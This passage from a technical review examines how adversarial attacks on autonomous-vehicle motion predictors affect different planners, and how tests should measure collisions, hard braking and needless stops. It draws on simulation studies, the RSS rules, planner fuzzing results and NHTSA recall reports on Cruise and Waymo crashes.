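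Suppose the expected-cost planner assigns a cost of $B$ to braking in either future, and a cost of $C$ to holding speed if the other car cuts in and zero if it doesn't. The planner brakes when $\pi C>B$, that is, when the probability $\pi$ of a cut-in exceeds $B/C$. If $C$ is five times $B$, the threshold is 0.2 and the attack makes the planner brake, but if $C$ is twenty times $B$, the threshold is 0.05 and the planner was already braking before the attack.

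With a collision limit of 5%, the planner has to brake at either probability. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and also brakes in both cases. The attack doesn't change what these two planners do, but only because they already brake for a cut-in that happens one time in ten.

### Inside a contingency planner

A contingency planner gives each predicted future its own branch. In the example, one branch continues at 20 m/s and the other slows down behind the car that cuts in. The branches must begin with the same action, because the car can only do one thing now and doesn't yet know which future it is in. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, express this condition for branches $i$ and $j$ as

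$$u_k^{i}=u_k^{j}\quad\text{for all steps } k<t_{ij},$$

where $u_k$ is the control input at step $k$ and $t_{ij}$ is the first step at which the car's observations can tell the two futures apart. From then on, the branches can differ. In their general formulation, every branch must stay safe in its own future, however improbable that future is. The probabilities affect only how much each branch counts in the total cost.

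The car carries out the start of the shared stretch, and the planner then rebuilds the whole tree from new observations. Cui and colleagues use one shared plan for the first second and a separate plan for the next four seconds of each future. Their planner chooses from about 240 first actions, each with about 260 continuations. *MARC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses the branching time for each scene. It simulates the ego vehicle in each future and branches at the latest moment when the simulated states are still close together.

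In the cut-in example, let the ego vehicle brake at $a$ during a shared first second. If the car then cuts in, the closing speed is $10-a$ and the gap is $15+a/2$, so the ego vehicle must brake at

$$b=\frac{(10-a)^2}{2(15+a/2)}.$$

Suppose the planner minimises $a^2+\pi b^2+(1-\pi)a^2$, where $\pi$ is the probability of a cut-in and the last term penalises speeding up again if the car stays in its lane. The best $a$ is about 0.1 m/s² when $\pi$ is 0.10 and 0.7 m/s² when it is 0.55.

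| Planner | Braking when the cut-in has probability 0.10 | At 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest mode | None | 2 m/s² |
| Expected cost, with $C=5B$ | None | 2 m/s² |
| Collision limit of 5% | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Worst case | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Contingency, at the start | 0.1 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |

The contingency planner's response stays mild only if the attack is brief. If the false probability stays at 0.55 while the gap shrinks, repeating the calculation at each replanning step gives braking of about 1.6 m/s² after one second and more than 2 m/s² within another half second. The ego vehicle is then braking harder than if it had started at once. Preparing for both futures gives the predictor time to correct its error before the vehicle brakes hard.

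### The same shift in reverse

Now suppose the car really is cutting in, and the attack lowers the probability of that path from 0.55 to 0.10. The likeliest-mode planner misses the threat and holds its speed. If the forecast recovers after 1.5 seconds, the gap is 10 m and the ego vehicle must brake at 5 m/s². If it recovers after 2 seconds, the gap is 5 m and the vehicle would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than it can manage.

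A contingency planner that keeps every branch safe has to act sooner. Suppose no branch may brake harder than 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle holds its speed for the one second that all branches share and then brakes at that rate, it needs a gap of at least 18.3 m at the start of that second. The gap shrinks to 18.3 m after about 0.7 seconds. From then on, the vehicle must slow down during the shared second, even if the cut-in has a probability of only 0.01.

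The collision-limit planner also keeps braking when the probability is 0.10. The attack would have to push the probability below 0.05 to mislead it. A tester should therefore find the thresholds at which the planner changes its behaviour before choosing how far the attack must shift the probability.

### What the usual errors miss

Suppose the car stays in its lane, and the predicted path for staying has an ADE of 0.3 m while the path for cutting in has an ADE of 1.8 m. The minADE, which is the lower of the two errors, is 0.3 m before and after the attack. A tester who reported only minADE would conclude that the attack had failed, even though it made a planner that uses only the likeliest path brake. Bouzidi and colleagues note more generally that mode probabilities affect displacement errors only indirectly.

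By contrast, a large error in the most probable path can overstate the harm if the planner still receives the true future and prepares for it. This error rises from 0.3 m to 1.8 m, but the contingency planner's initial braking rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 m/s².

These results also make some attack figures harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Trajectron++, they scored only its most probable path. Part of the increase in error could have come from the attack changing which path ranked first, while the true future was still among the other predicted paths.

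Two additional numbers would expose the shift. One is the probability given to the path closest to the truth, which drops from 0.90 to 0.45 in the false-threat example. The other is the total probability of paths that conflict with the ego plan,

$$P_{\text{conflict}}=\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathbf 1[Y_i\text{ conflicts with the ego plan}],$$

which rises from 0.10 to 0.55. The tester should calculate it against the plan made without the attack. If the planner has already responded by braking, the new plan may no longer conflict with anything.

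### When extra futures don't help

All the predicted paths come from the same recorded history, so an attack on the history can move them together. In the RobustTraj experiments by Cao and colleagues, the attack's search targeted a single representative path, yet position shifts of up to 0.5 m raised the average error of even the best of five predicted paths from 1.86 m to 5.09 m. Even if this attack was unrealistically strong, the result shows that the five paths don't fail independently.

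The true future can also disappear from the set. Zheng and colleagues point out that the safety constraints cover only the futures in the tree. They also describe planners that treat a manoeuvre as settled once its probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95. With that rule, an attack that raised the probability of staying in lane from 0.45 to 0.96 could remove the cut-in branch and its protection, even though the predictor still output the cut-in path.

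An attack can cause braking just by adding a false future. A worst-case planner may brake hard for a crossing with a probability of 1%. A contingency planner can have the same problem during its shared stretch, because the formula from Cui and colleagues takes the worst cost over all futures for the first second. A false path that enters the ego lane within that second therefore affects the immediate action, whatever its probability. If the path enters three seconds ahead, the planner has time to postpone the decision.

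Some planners draw sample futures from the predictor and weight them equally. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this after fixing a shared short-term segment. An attack on the probabilities can still affect such a planner, because a more probable future appears in more samples. With 20 samples, raising the probability of a cut-in from 0.10 to 0.55 would raise the expected number of samples containing one from 2 to 11.

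*CoPlanner* also checks several candidate short-term segments for safety, rule compliance, comfort and progress, and triggers emergency braking if all of them score zero. An attack that made every segment score zero would therefore cause the planner to brake without comparing longer futures. Tests of such planners should record how often emergency braking is triggered and how hard the car brakes.

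### Contingency planning in ordinary traffic

Three studies show what contingency planning can do when nobody is attacking the predictor. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) tested it in the CARLA simulator on left turns, right turns and overtaking, where another driver might or might not make room. The best approach was to begin the manoeuvre, for example by edging into the intersection, and then continue or wait depending on what the other driver did.

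They ran each method 90 times, in places it had not seen during training. A run counted as a near-expert success if the car reached its goal as quickly as an expert would, without a near-collision. The contingency planner had 82 near-expert successes. A planner that chose one fixed path to suit everything the other driver might do always reached the goal but never had a near-expert success. In the left turns, for example, it always waited for the oncoming car to pass. Another planner chose the other driver's path as well as its own, as if it controlled both cars. It had 30 near-expert successes, and near-collisions whenever the other driver didn't yield.

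Planning for a single outcome can therefore make a car too slow or too bold, depending on how the planner treats the other driver. But the contingency planner succeeded by watching how the other driver responded, and an attacker may be able to fake that response, for example by slowing briefly as if to yield. The study didn't test drivers who tried to mislead the planner.

Cui and colleagues made a more direct comparison by keeping the predictor fixed and changing only the planner. Their predictor gives 15 futures for the whole scene. They connected it to a planner that picks one long plan by expected cost, then to their contingency planner. Each simulation recreated about 18 seconds of a difficult recorded drive and let other road users react if the ego vehicle departed from the recording.

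The car collided in 12.80% of simulations with the single plan and 7.93% with the contingency planner. It also travelled further on average with the contingency planner, 62.7 m compared with 55.9 m, so the improvement didn't come simply from driving slowly. All the collision rates in the paper fit a total of 164 simulations, which would mean 21 collisions with the single plan and 13 with the contingency planner. By the paired test described earlier, that difference is clearly larger than chance only if the contingency planner crashed in at most two scenes where the single plan did not.

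Contingency planning reduced collisions for five of the six other predictors. On the same assumption about the total, the reductions ranged from one collision to eight. With the sixth predictor, CVAE, collisions rose from 14 to 16, although CVAE had the fewest collisions of any predictor with the single-plan planner. The benefit of contingency planning evidently depends on which futures the predictor supplies.

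In another experiment, Cui and colleagues gave all 15 futures equal probability. The collision rate rose only from 7.93% to 9.15%, an increase of about two collisions, which suggests the contingency planner doesn't rely heavily on accurate probabilities. But equal probabilities don't favor any particular future, while an attacker would look for the scenes and the shift in probabilities that do the most damage.

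### A noise test close to the probability shift

Li and colleagues tested each version of their planner in 100 randomly initialised runs in which a neighbouring car cut in without cooperating. The version without branches did not react until a cut-in became the most probable prediction.

| Version of the planner | Average hardest braking | Average closest distance | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
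| No branches | 3.48 m/s² | 1.37 m | 83 |
| Fixed branching time | 2.52 m/s² | 2.53 m | 93 |
| Branching time chosen for each scene | 1.63 m/s² | 3.45 m | 96 |
| The same, with extra weight on dangerous futures | 1.14 m/s² | 4.12 m | 100 |

Adding branches made the car respond earlier and brake more gently, as in the missed-threat example. The differences among the branching versions are less certain, because even 100 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 3.7%.

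The extra weight in the last row comes from conditional value-at-risk, a measure that concentrates on the worst share of outcomes. With two futures, where the cut-in is the costlier one and has probability $\pi$, the formula gives it an effective weight of

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how cautious the planner is. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the cut-in gets full weight at both 0.10 and 0.55, so the attack in the example changes nothing in either direction. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weight moves from 0.2 to 1. A cautious setting therefore protects against some shifts in probability, but it also makes the planner treat a 10% risk as a certainty.

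In a separate test, the neighbouring car stayed in its lane while Li and colleagues added noise that made the predictor favour a lane change for 3.5 seconds. They compared their contingency planner with EPSILON, an earlier planner that considers several futures when choosing a manoeuvre but plans its path for only one. Both planners used the same predictor. EPSILON switched its manoeuvre and reached a peak acceleration or braking of 1.13 m/s², compared with 0.78 m/s² for the contingency planner.

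This is a false threat much like the shift from 0.10 to 0.55, and the contingency planner handled it more smoothly. But neither figure is close to hard braking, and the results include no noise-free run of the same scene, so they don't show how much braking the noise caused. The noise wasn't optimized to do the most damage. The two planners also differ in more than their use of branches.

### The missing attack comparison

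A literature search found no study that attacked the same predictor when paired with a single-future planner and with a contingency planner. In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues compared two planners under attack, but neither was a contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues compared both kinds of planner, but without an attack.

Recent work hasn't filled the gap. *CogDrive* (2025) plans a short emergency path meant to be safe in every predicted future, followed by a longer path for when the true future becomes clear. This might limit the effect of a false ranking, but the plan's safety still depends on the predicted futures. Zheng and colleagues observe that contingency methods for physical hazards usually have formal guarantees, while those for inputs unlike the training data rely mostly on experiments. An attacked history is probably an input unlike the training data.

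Bouzidi and colleagues have published their code, which already runs the same predictors with both planners, so a tester could add attacked histories to it. The comparison needs four sets of runs: each planner with and without the attack. If $H$ is a measure of harm, such as the collision rate or average peak braking, the protection that contingency planning adds is

$$\big(H_{\text{single}}^{\text{attack}}-H_{\text{single}}^{\text{none}}\big)-\big(H_{\text{contingency}}^{\text{attack}}-H_{\text{contingency}}^{\text{none}}\big).$$

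Suppose both planners used the predictor MTR, and an attack raised at-fault collisions from six to twelve for the single-future planner and from four to ten for the contingency planner. The contingency planner would still have fewer collisions, but it would have given no extra protection against the attack, because both planners had six more collisions than before.

The tester should also search for a separate attack against each planner. An attack designed to change which path is ranked most probable is likely to look weak against a contingency planner, which doesn't depend on the ranking. A fairer search against that planner would try to remove the true future from the predictions or add a conflict within the shared stretch.

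Swapping parts of the forecast can then show whether an attack works through the predicted paths or their probabilities. In one run, the planner receives the attacked paths with the original probabilities, and in another it receives the original paths with the attacked probabilities. If only the second run causes braking, the attack works through the probabilities. The swap requires matching each attacked path to its original, which is easy when the paths barely move but may be impossible when the attack replaces one manoeuvre with another.

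## Testing whether a cautious planner absorbs the error or stops needlessly

A planner can limit the effect of a wrong forecast through contingency planning, which prepares for several possible futures, or by driving more cautiously. Caution usually helps when the forecast misses a real threat. When the forecast predicts a false threat, some kinds of caution make the car react less strongly, but others make it stop needlessly.

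### Five forms of caution

| Form of caution | After a missed threat | After a false threat |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gaps and clearances | More room to react | More false paths count as conflicts |
| Lower speed | Shorter stopping distance | Gentler braking |
| Worst-case assumptions about others | The plan already allows for the hidden movement | The forecast changes little, but the car may already be slow or stationary |
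| Rule-based following | Braking starts only once the other car is in the lane | The planner ignores a forecast lane change |
| Separate emergency brake | Late braking, if the sensors detect the threat | It can't cancel braking that the planner has ordered |

Driving slower helps whether or not the crossing car is real, because stopping in 12 m requires braking at 9.4 m/s² from 15 m/s but only 6 m/s² from 12 m/s. At the lower speed, the journey takes a quarter longer.

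A planner that makes worst-case assumptions allows for everywhere another road user could get to, however unlikely. Cars side by side in adjacent lanes are about 2 m apart, and a car accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² closes that gap in 2 seconds. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that carries out an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback would still exist at the next step, for every position the others could reach. Otherwise it switches to the fallback prepared one step earlier. Attacking the most likely forecast doesn't remove that fallback. However, the planner assumes that others obey traffic rules, so a driver who breaks them could still cause a crash.

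A rule-based following planner sets the car's speed by the gap to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. Hiding a lane change from this planner has little effect, because it never anticipates lane changes and always responds to them late. The rule-based planner in AdvDO crashed more often partly because it couldn't swerve.

An emergency brake that works from measured positions doesn't need the learned predictor, but it may have very little time. The hidden-collision attack of Schumann and colleagues leaves 1.2 seconds. If the brake took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car at 8 m/s², the car would end up only 3.2 m behind where it would have been without braking. That is less than a car's length, but sometimes enough to avoid contact, so a test that leaves the brake out can overstate the danger of a missed threat. In the *SoK* survey, Zhang and colleagues count a planning error as reaching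 physical impact only if later controls and safety overrides don't neutralise it.

### One clearance, two outcomes

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 8 m/s along a narrow one-way street, with a parked car on one side and a wall on the other. The gap between them is 1.5 m wider than the ego vehicle. The planner leaves exactly its required clearance beside the parked car and won't pass if the forecast leaves less.

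In one case, the forecast shows the parked car staying still, but it edges out by 0.8 m just as the ego vehicle passes. In the other, the car stays still, but the forecast shows it 0.7 m further out than it is, which leaves 0.8 m to spare.

| Required clearance | Missed threat: car moves out 0.8 m | False threat: forecast moves it out 0.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Collision | Ego vehicle passes |
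| 1 m | Ego vehicle passes with 0.2 m left | Ego vehicle stops |

The larger clearance prevents the collision but also makes the ego vehicle stop for a harmless false threat. If the false forecast appears 20 m ahead, stopping takes only 1.6 m/s² of braking, so a test that counted only collisions and hard braking would miss the stop. The vehicle would still block the street for as long as the false forecast lasted.

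More generally, let $W$ be the spare width, $y$ the hidden movement and $x$ the false one. A clearance $m$ avoids both the collision and the stop only if

$$y<m\le W-x.$$

Such a clearance exists only if $x+y<W$. Here $x+y$ equals $W$, so no fixed clearance works. If the street were half a metre wider, a clearance of 1 m would handle both cases. Slowing down could also help. A car travelling at 3 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² stops 0.75 m after it starts to brake, so it has a better chance of reacting to the parked car's real movement.

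### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. The car can still be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it.

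The simplest rule gives the minimum distance between a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, and $b_{\min}$ is its gentlest braking afterwards. $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign on the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

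Take a response time of 0.5 seconds, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s². If both cars travel at 15 m/s, the minimum distance is

$$7.5+0.25+32-14.1\approx 25.7\text{ m}.$$

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. RSS applies such rules to each nearby car separately. Each application sets a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle must obey the lowest one.

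The formula uses distances, speeds and assumed limits, but no forecast. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that its worst-case approach removes the need to estimate what other road users intend. A false history can mislead a neural network, but it changes the distance the formula gives only if it also changes a car's current position or speed.

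Suppose a forecast fails to predict a lane change, and a car at 10 m/s enters the lane 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle, travelling at 15 m/s. RSS now requires a gap of at least 33.5 m, so the ego vehicle must brake whatever the forecast shows. If it holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it matches the other car's speed with more than 6 m between them. If the other car braked at 8 m/s² as soon as it cut in, the cars would collide, and RSS would hold the driver who cut in responsible.

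RSS helps much less with false threats. It can make the ego vehicle brake when the planner wouldn't, but it can't release the brakes when the planner stops for a car that isn't coming. Under RSS, the rear driver is usually responsible for a rear-end crash, so RSS can also hide the harm, as nuPlan's at-fault collision rate can. Suppose a false threat makes the ego vehicle brake at 9 m/s², and the driver behind has kept exactly the 25.7 m gap that the formula requires. The ego vehicle stops in about 1.6 m less than the formula allows for, so in the worst case the driver behind would hit it.

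The assumed limits determine how cautious the rule is. With an unlimited $b_{\max}$, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, and the minimum distance in the example rises to 39.8 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values. A tester who adds RSS to an attack experiment should report the values used, because they affect both how many collisions RSS prevents and how much space it requires.

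### A rule-based planner with constant-velocity forecasts

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, the planner that Distelzweig and colleagues later tested. PDM-Closed forecasts that every other road user will keep a constant velocity. It then generates 15 plans for the ego vehicle by combining five target speeds with three positions: the lane centre and 1 m to either side. Each plan follows the Intelligent Driver Model. The planner simulates all 15 for 4 seconds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even that plan would lead to a collision within 2 seconds, the planner triggers emergency braking.

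On 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in reactive traffic and 93 in replayed traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73, and the Intelligent Driver Model alone scored 77 and 76.

PDM-Closed forecasts other vehicles at constant velocity, so it has no neural network for an attack on a learned predictor to target. The attacker would have to change the other car's current speed or heading, though a small change could be enough. At 15 m/s, turning the heading 2° towards the ego vehicle shifts the forecast sideways by about 2.1 m over 4 seconds. If both cars are 1.7 m wide and their centres are 3.7 m apart, the gap between them is 2 m, so the forecast just predicts contact. PDM-Closed could respond by choosing a plan 1 m further away or a lower speed, and the conflict is too far ahead to trigger its emergency brake.

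These scores come from tests without an attack, so they don't show that constant-velocity forecasts are safe under attack. The forecasts also miss every lane change until the other car starts to turn. A learned forecast under attack can still be worse than a constant-velocity one, because it can predict a false threat when the other car is driving straight.

As a control, a tester can rerun the attacked scene with constant-velocity forecasts, keeping the planner and the altered path the same. If the hard brake disappears, the learned predictor probably caused it. If it remains, the other car's actual movement may have been enough to cause it.

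How much this planner needs forecasts is unclear. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecasting step, the score in reactive traffic fell only from 92 to 86. Distelzweig and colleagues saw a much larger drop, to 41.1, in replayed traffic. Part of the difference may be that reactive cars can brake when the ego vehicle makes a mistake. The two groups may also have removed different information.

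The high scores depend on easy conditions too. The simulator gave the planner perfect perception, and PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that PDM-Closed scores 92 on the usual scenes but 41 on interPlan, a harder set. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scored 25 on interPlan. An attack test that used only the usual scenes could overstate how well rule-based planning defends against attacks.

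*Mosaic* also combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner and makes an emergency stop if neither produces an acceptable plan. It raises the braking in that stop from 4.05 to 8 m/s², because the lower figure is nuPlan's comfort limit. This shortens the stopping distance from 20 m/s from 49 m to 25 m. The shorter stop could prevent a collision after a missed threat, but if a false forecast made both plans unacceptable, the car would brake needlessly and about twice as hard.

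### Planners that stop for harmless objects

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found the opposite problem in planners built for real vehicles. They tested the decision-making code of two open-source systems, Baidu Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware.AI (version 1.14.0), for cases where harmless objects or road users made the planner stop or abandon a necessary manoeuvre.

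The testing tool, PlanFuzz, starts from rules about what should not affect the car. For example, a stationary object completely outside the car's lane should not stop the car from following that lane. PlanFuzz adds objects to a recorded scene, moves any that break the rules, and runs the planner. It measures how close the planner's code came to a decision to stop, then keeps the scenes that came closest and alters them again. The planner receives each object's true position and size, so a detection error can't explain the result.

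The scenes came from 40 simulated drives covering eight situations, including lane following, lane changes and intersections. Each planning decision was a starting point for the search. The evaluation section gives the number of starting points as 28,789, but the introduction gives 11,912.

PlanFuzz found nine separate flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from ever changing lanes, and one could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute eight to overcautious rules or settings and one to a probable programming bug. They checked every case by hand and found no false alarms.

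Clearance rules can cause such a flaw. Apollo 5.0 required 0.4 m between the car and a stationary object on each side. A car 2.11 m wide therefore needed 2.91 m between the objects, but some urban lanes are only 2.7 m wide. Objects just outside such a lane can make Apollo treat it as blocked even when it is empty. Autoware required 1.2 m on each side, so a car 2 m wide needed 4.4 m, more than the width of an ordinary lane.

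The team then tested three of the flaws on the complete driving systems in a simulator, more than ten times each. In the Autoware case, the car stopped about 10 m before the objects and was still there half an hour later. They also recorded sensor data while a person drove a real car past roadside objects. Autoware planned a stop in every frame, but it wasn't controlling the car, so this test doesn't show that the car would have carried out the stop.

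The nine flaws are distinct faults in the code, so their number doesn't show how often a car would stop on an ordinary drive. The study also didn't attack a predictor, but two of the flaws are relevant to such an attack because they involve checks on the paths of a pedestrian leaving an intersection and a vehicle in another lane. If a planner already stops for a harmless path that passes nearby, a forecast error of a few centimetres could trigger the same stop.

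Choosing objects at random may not reveal such flaws. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours, while PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average. The comparison favoured PlanFuzz because it used starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simply reducing the clearances could cause collisions. They suggest varying the clearance with speed, because a slower car needs less room. In the narrow-street example, the planner could then drive slowly past the parked car instead of stopping.

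### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also stop because traffic leaves it no path it considers safe. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this in robots moving through crowds and calls it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rejects every way forward and the robot stands still, even though a person could get through.

Uncertainty is one cause of freezing. The further ahead a planner predicts, the more places each person might be, until the possible positions block every path. But Trautman and Krause concluded that the quality of the predictions has little to do with freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also points out that a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of where everyone would go, if its planner doesn't allow for people making room for it.

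The same thing can happen when a car merges. Suppose traffic in the next lane moves at 10 m/s with 20 m between cars. The RSS values used above give a minimum following distance of 14.1 m at that speed. A planner that required this distance both ahead and behind would need a gap of about 33 m for a 5 m car, so even with perfect forecasts it would wait until another driver made room. The 2017 RSS paper rejects a similar rule, that a lane change must never affect anyone else, because it would block traffic.

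Caution of this kind doesn't guarantee safety either. A follow-up, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested planners in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. The planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the one that did.

A car that freezes in dense traffic during an attack test may have frozen without the attack. But an attack could make freezing more likely by adding false paths or making the predictor less certain, so the test should include traffic dense enough to leave the planner few options.

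### Recent tests of safety layers

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show both sides of the trade-off, mostly with perception errors. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a separate safety layer in the CARLA simulator. It finds obstacles from LiDAR with a fixed geometric method and brakes if the main driving network has missed one. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed the network's commands from a drive on an empty road. They ran each combination ten times:

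| System | Obstacle in the ego lane: runs with a collision | Harmless obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the safety layer and lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The basic safety layer prevented every collision but stopped the car for an obstacle that posed no danger. Giving the layer the lane positions restored most of the lost progress, because it could then ease off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane instead of braking. All the obstacles were stationary, so the results may not carry over to a car that might cut in.

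Bansal and colleagues ended each CARLA run when the car stopped, so the test can't distinguish a brief stop from a permanent one. In a separate nuPlan test, the safety layer passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could change its route. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, so a warning that lets the planner steer around an obstacle can allow the car to continue when simply braking would stop it.

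A separate brake also depends on its sensors. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested emergency-braking controllers that temporarily stopped detecting the vehicle ahead. When the vehicle went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, braking began 0.6 seconds late on average and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when detection resumed. This kind of brake may protect against an attacker who only drives an altered path, but not against one who tampers with sensing.

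*AutoAgent0* (2026) checks the plans of existing driving networks and looks for another manoeuvre if none passes. In Fail2Drive, a set of unusual CARLA scenes, it nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some of the scenes where it avoided a collision, the car stopped because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre. None of these three studies tested its safety layer on the output of an attacked motion predictor, so it is still unknown how often such a layer would absorb a false forecast.

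### What to measure together

Any planner can reduce its collisions by stopping more often. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore argues that tests should report how often a system falls back on its emergency responses alongside its collision rate. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) does this for adaptive cruise control, recording collisions, gaps that became too small, jerk, and the share of time steps in which the emergency action took over.

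For an attack on a predictor, four results belong together, each compared with an unattacked run of the same scene:

| Result | What to record |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Number and type, including rear-end collisions that aren't the ego vehicle's fault |
| Hard brakes | Peak deceleration, duration and whether a real conflict existed |
| Lost progress | Distance lost, time stationary and manoeuvres abandoned |
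| Blocked traffic | Delay to other vehicles |

If vehicle $j$ needs time $t_j$ to pass through the scene, the blocked traffic is

$$\sum_j\left(t_j^{\text{attack}}-t_j^{\text{none}}\right).$$

If the ego vehicle stops and six cars each wait 20 seconds behind it, the total delay is two minutes. Measuring this delay requires traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle and simulations long enough to show whether the ego vehicle starts moving again. nuPlan's scenes last only 15 seconds. Its overall score can be zero for either a crash or a lack of progress, so readers can't tell from the score alone which one the attack caused.

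The tester should also repeat the attack with several clearances or RSS settings. Plotting collisions after missed threats against needless stops after false ones shows whether a defence reduces collisions for the same number of needless stops or only trades one for the other. If one planner has half as many collisions as another but stops needlessly three times as often, changing the settings alone might produce the same difference.

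## Comparing test results with recorded road incidents

Driverless cars have crashed after mispredicting other road users, with no attacker involved. Companies described several of these crashes in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Unlike most attack tests, these reports cover complete driving systems among real road users. But they are the companies' own accounts. They also start from a crash, so they can't show how often a wrong prediction does no harm.

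### Crashes after a wrong forecast

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the system predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path. The reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the turn lane, continued straight and hit the Cruise vehicle at the right rear. *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that the crash injured two people.

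This forecast included a false threat, a right turn that never happened, and missed a real one, the path the other car actually took. The Cruise vehicle braked for the predicted turn and stopped in the other car's actual path. In the simulated fake lane change, the likely victim was a driver following behind, whereas here the mispredicted car itself caused the impact.

Police put most of the blame on the other driver, and Cruise described the braking as a choice between two risks. The forecast still mattered, because Cruise concluded that its updated software, released on 6 July, would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. That check resembles the true-future run described earlier, but it is weaker evidence because the update changed more than this one forecast.

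Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. A single event gives a very uncertain rate, with a 95% interval from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million. The rate also depends on how often a speeding car happens to be in the turn lane, whereas an attacker would create that situation deliberately.

In the next case, a missed threat, a Cruise vehicle ran into the back of an articulated bus (a long bus with two sections joined by a pivot) on 23 March 2023. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and its rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section. The system kept predicting that the front section would move forward and take the rear section with it, but the bus was slowing down, and the car began to brake too late. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the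 Cruise vehicle and no injuries. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles within two days.

The error probably lasted through many planning cycles, and the rear of the bus was directly ahead of the car. A rule based on the measured gap and speed, such as the RSS distance rule, wouldn't have depended on a prediction of what the hidden section would do. With such a rule, the car might have braked sooner, but the report gives neither the gap nor the speeds, so we can't tell from it whether the car would have stopped in time.

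On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, two Waymo vehicles hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. The tow truck was driving in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. The first Waymo vehicle came up from behind in that lane and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and the second Waymo vehicle hit the pickup a few minutes later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) attributes the fault to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Both contacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo updated its 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

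The report doesn't describe the predicted path or how either car's planner responded, so this case is weaker evidence on planning than the others. The second contact is still informative because cars in a fleet share their software, so a scene that misleads one can mislead the next. Attack papers usually test whether an attack works on one system across many scenes, but on a road the number of cars that pass the same scene also matters.

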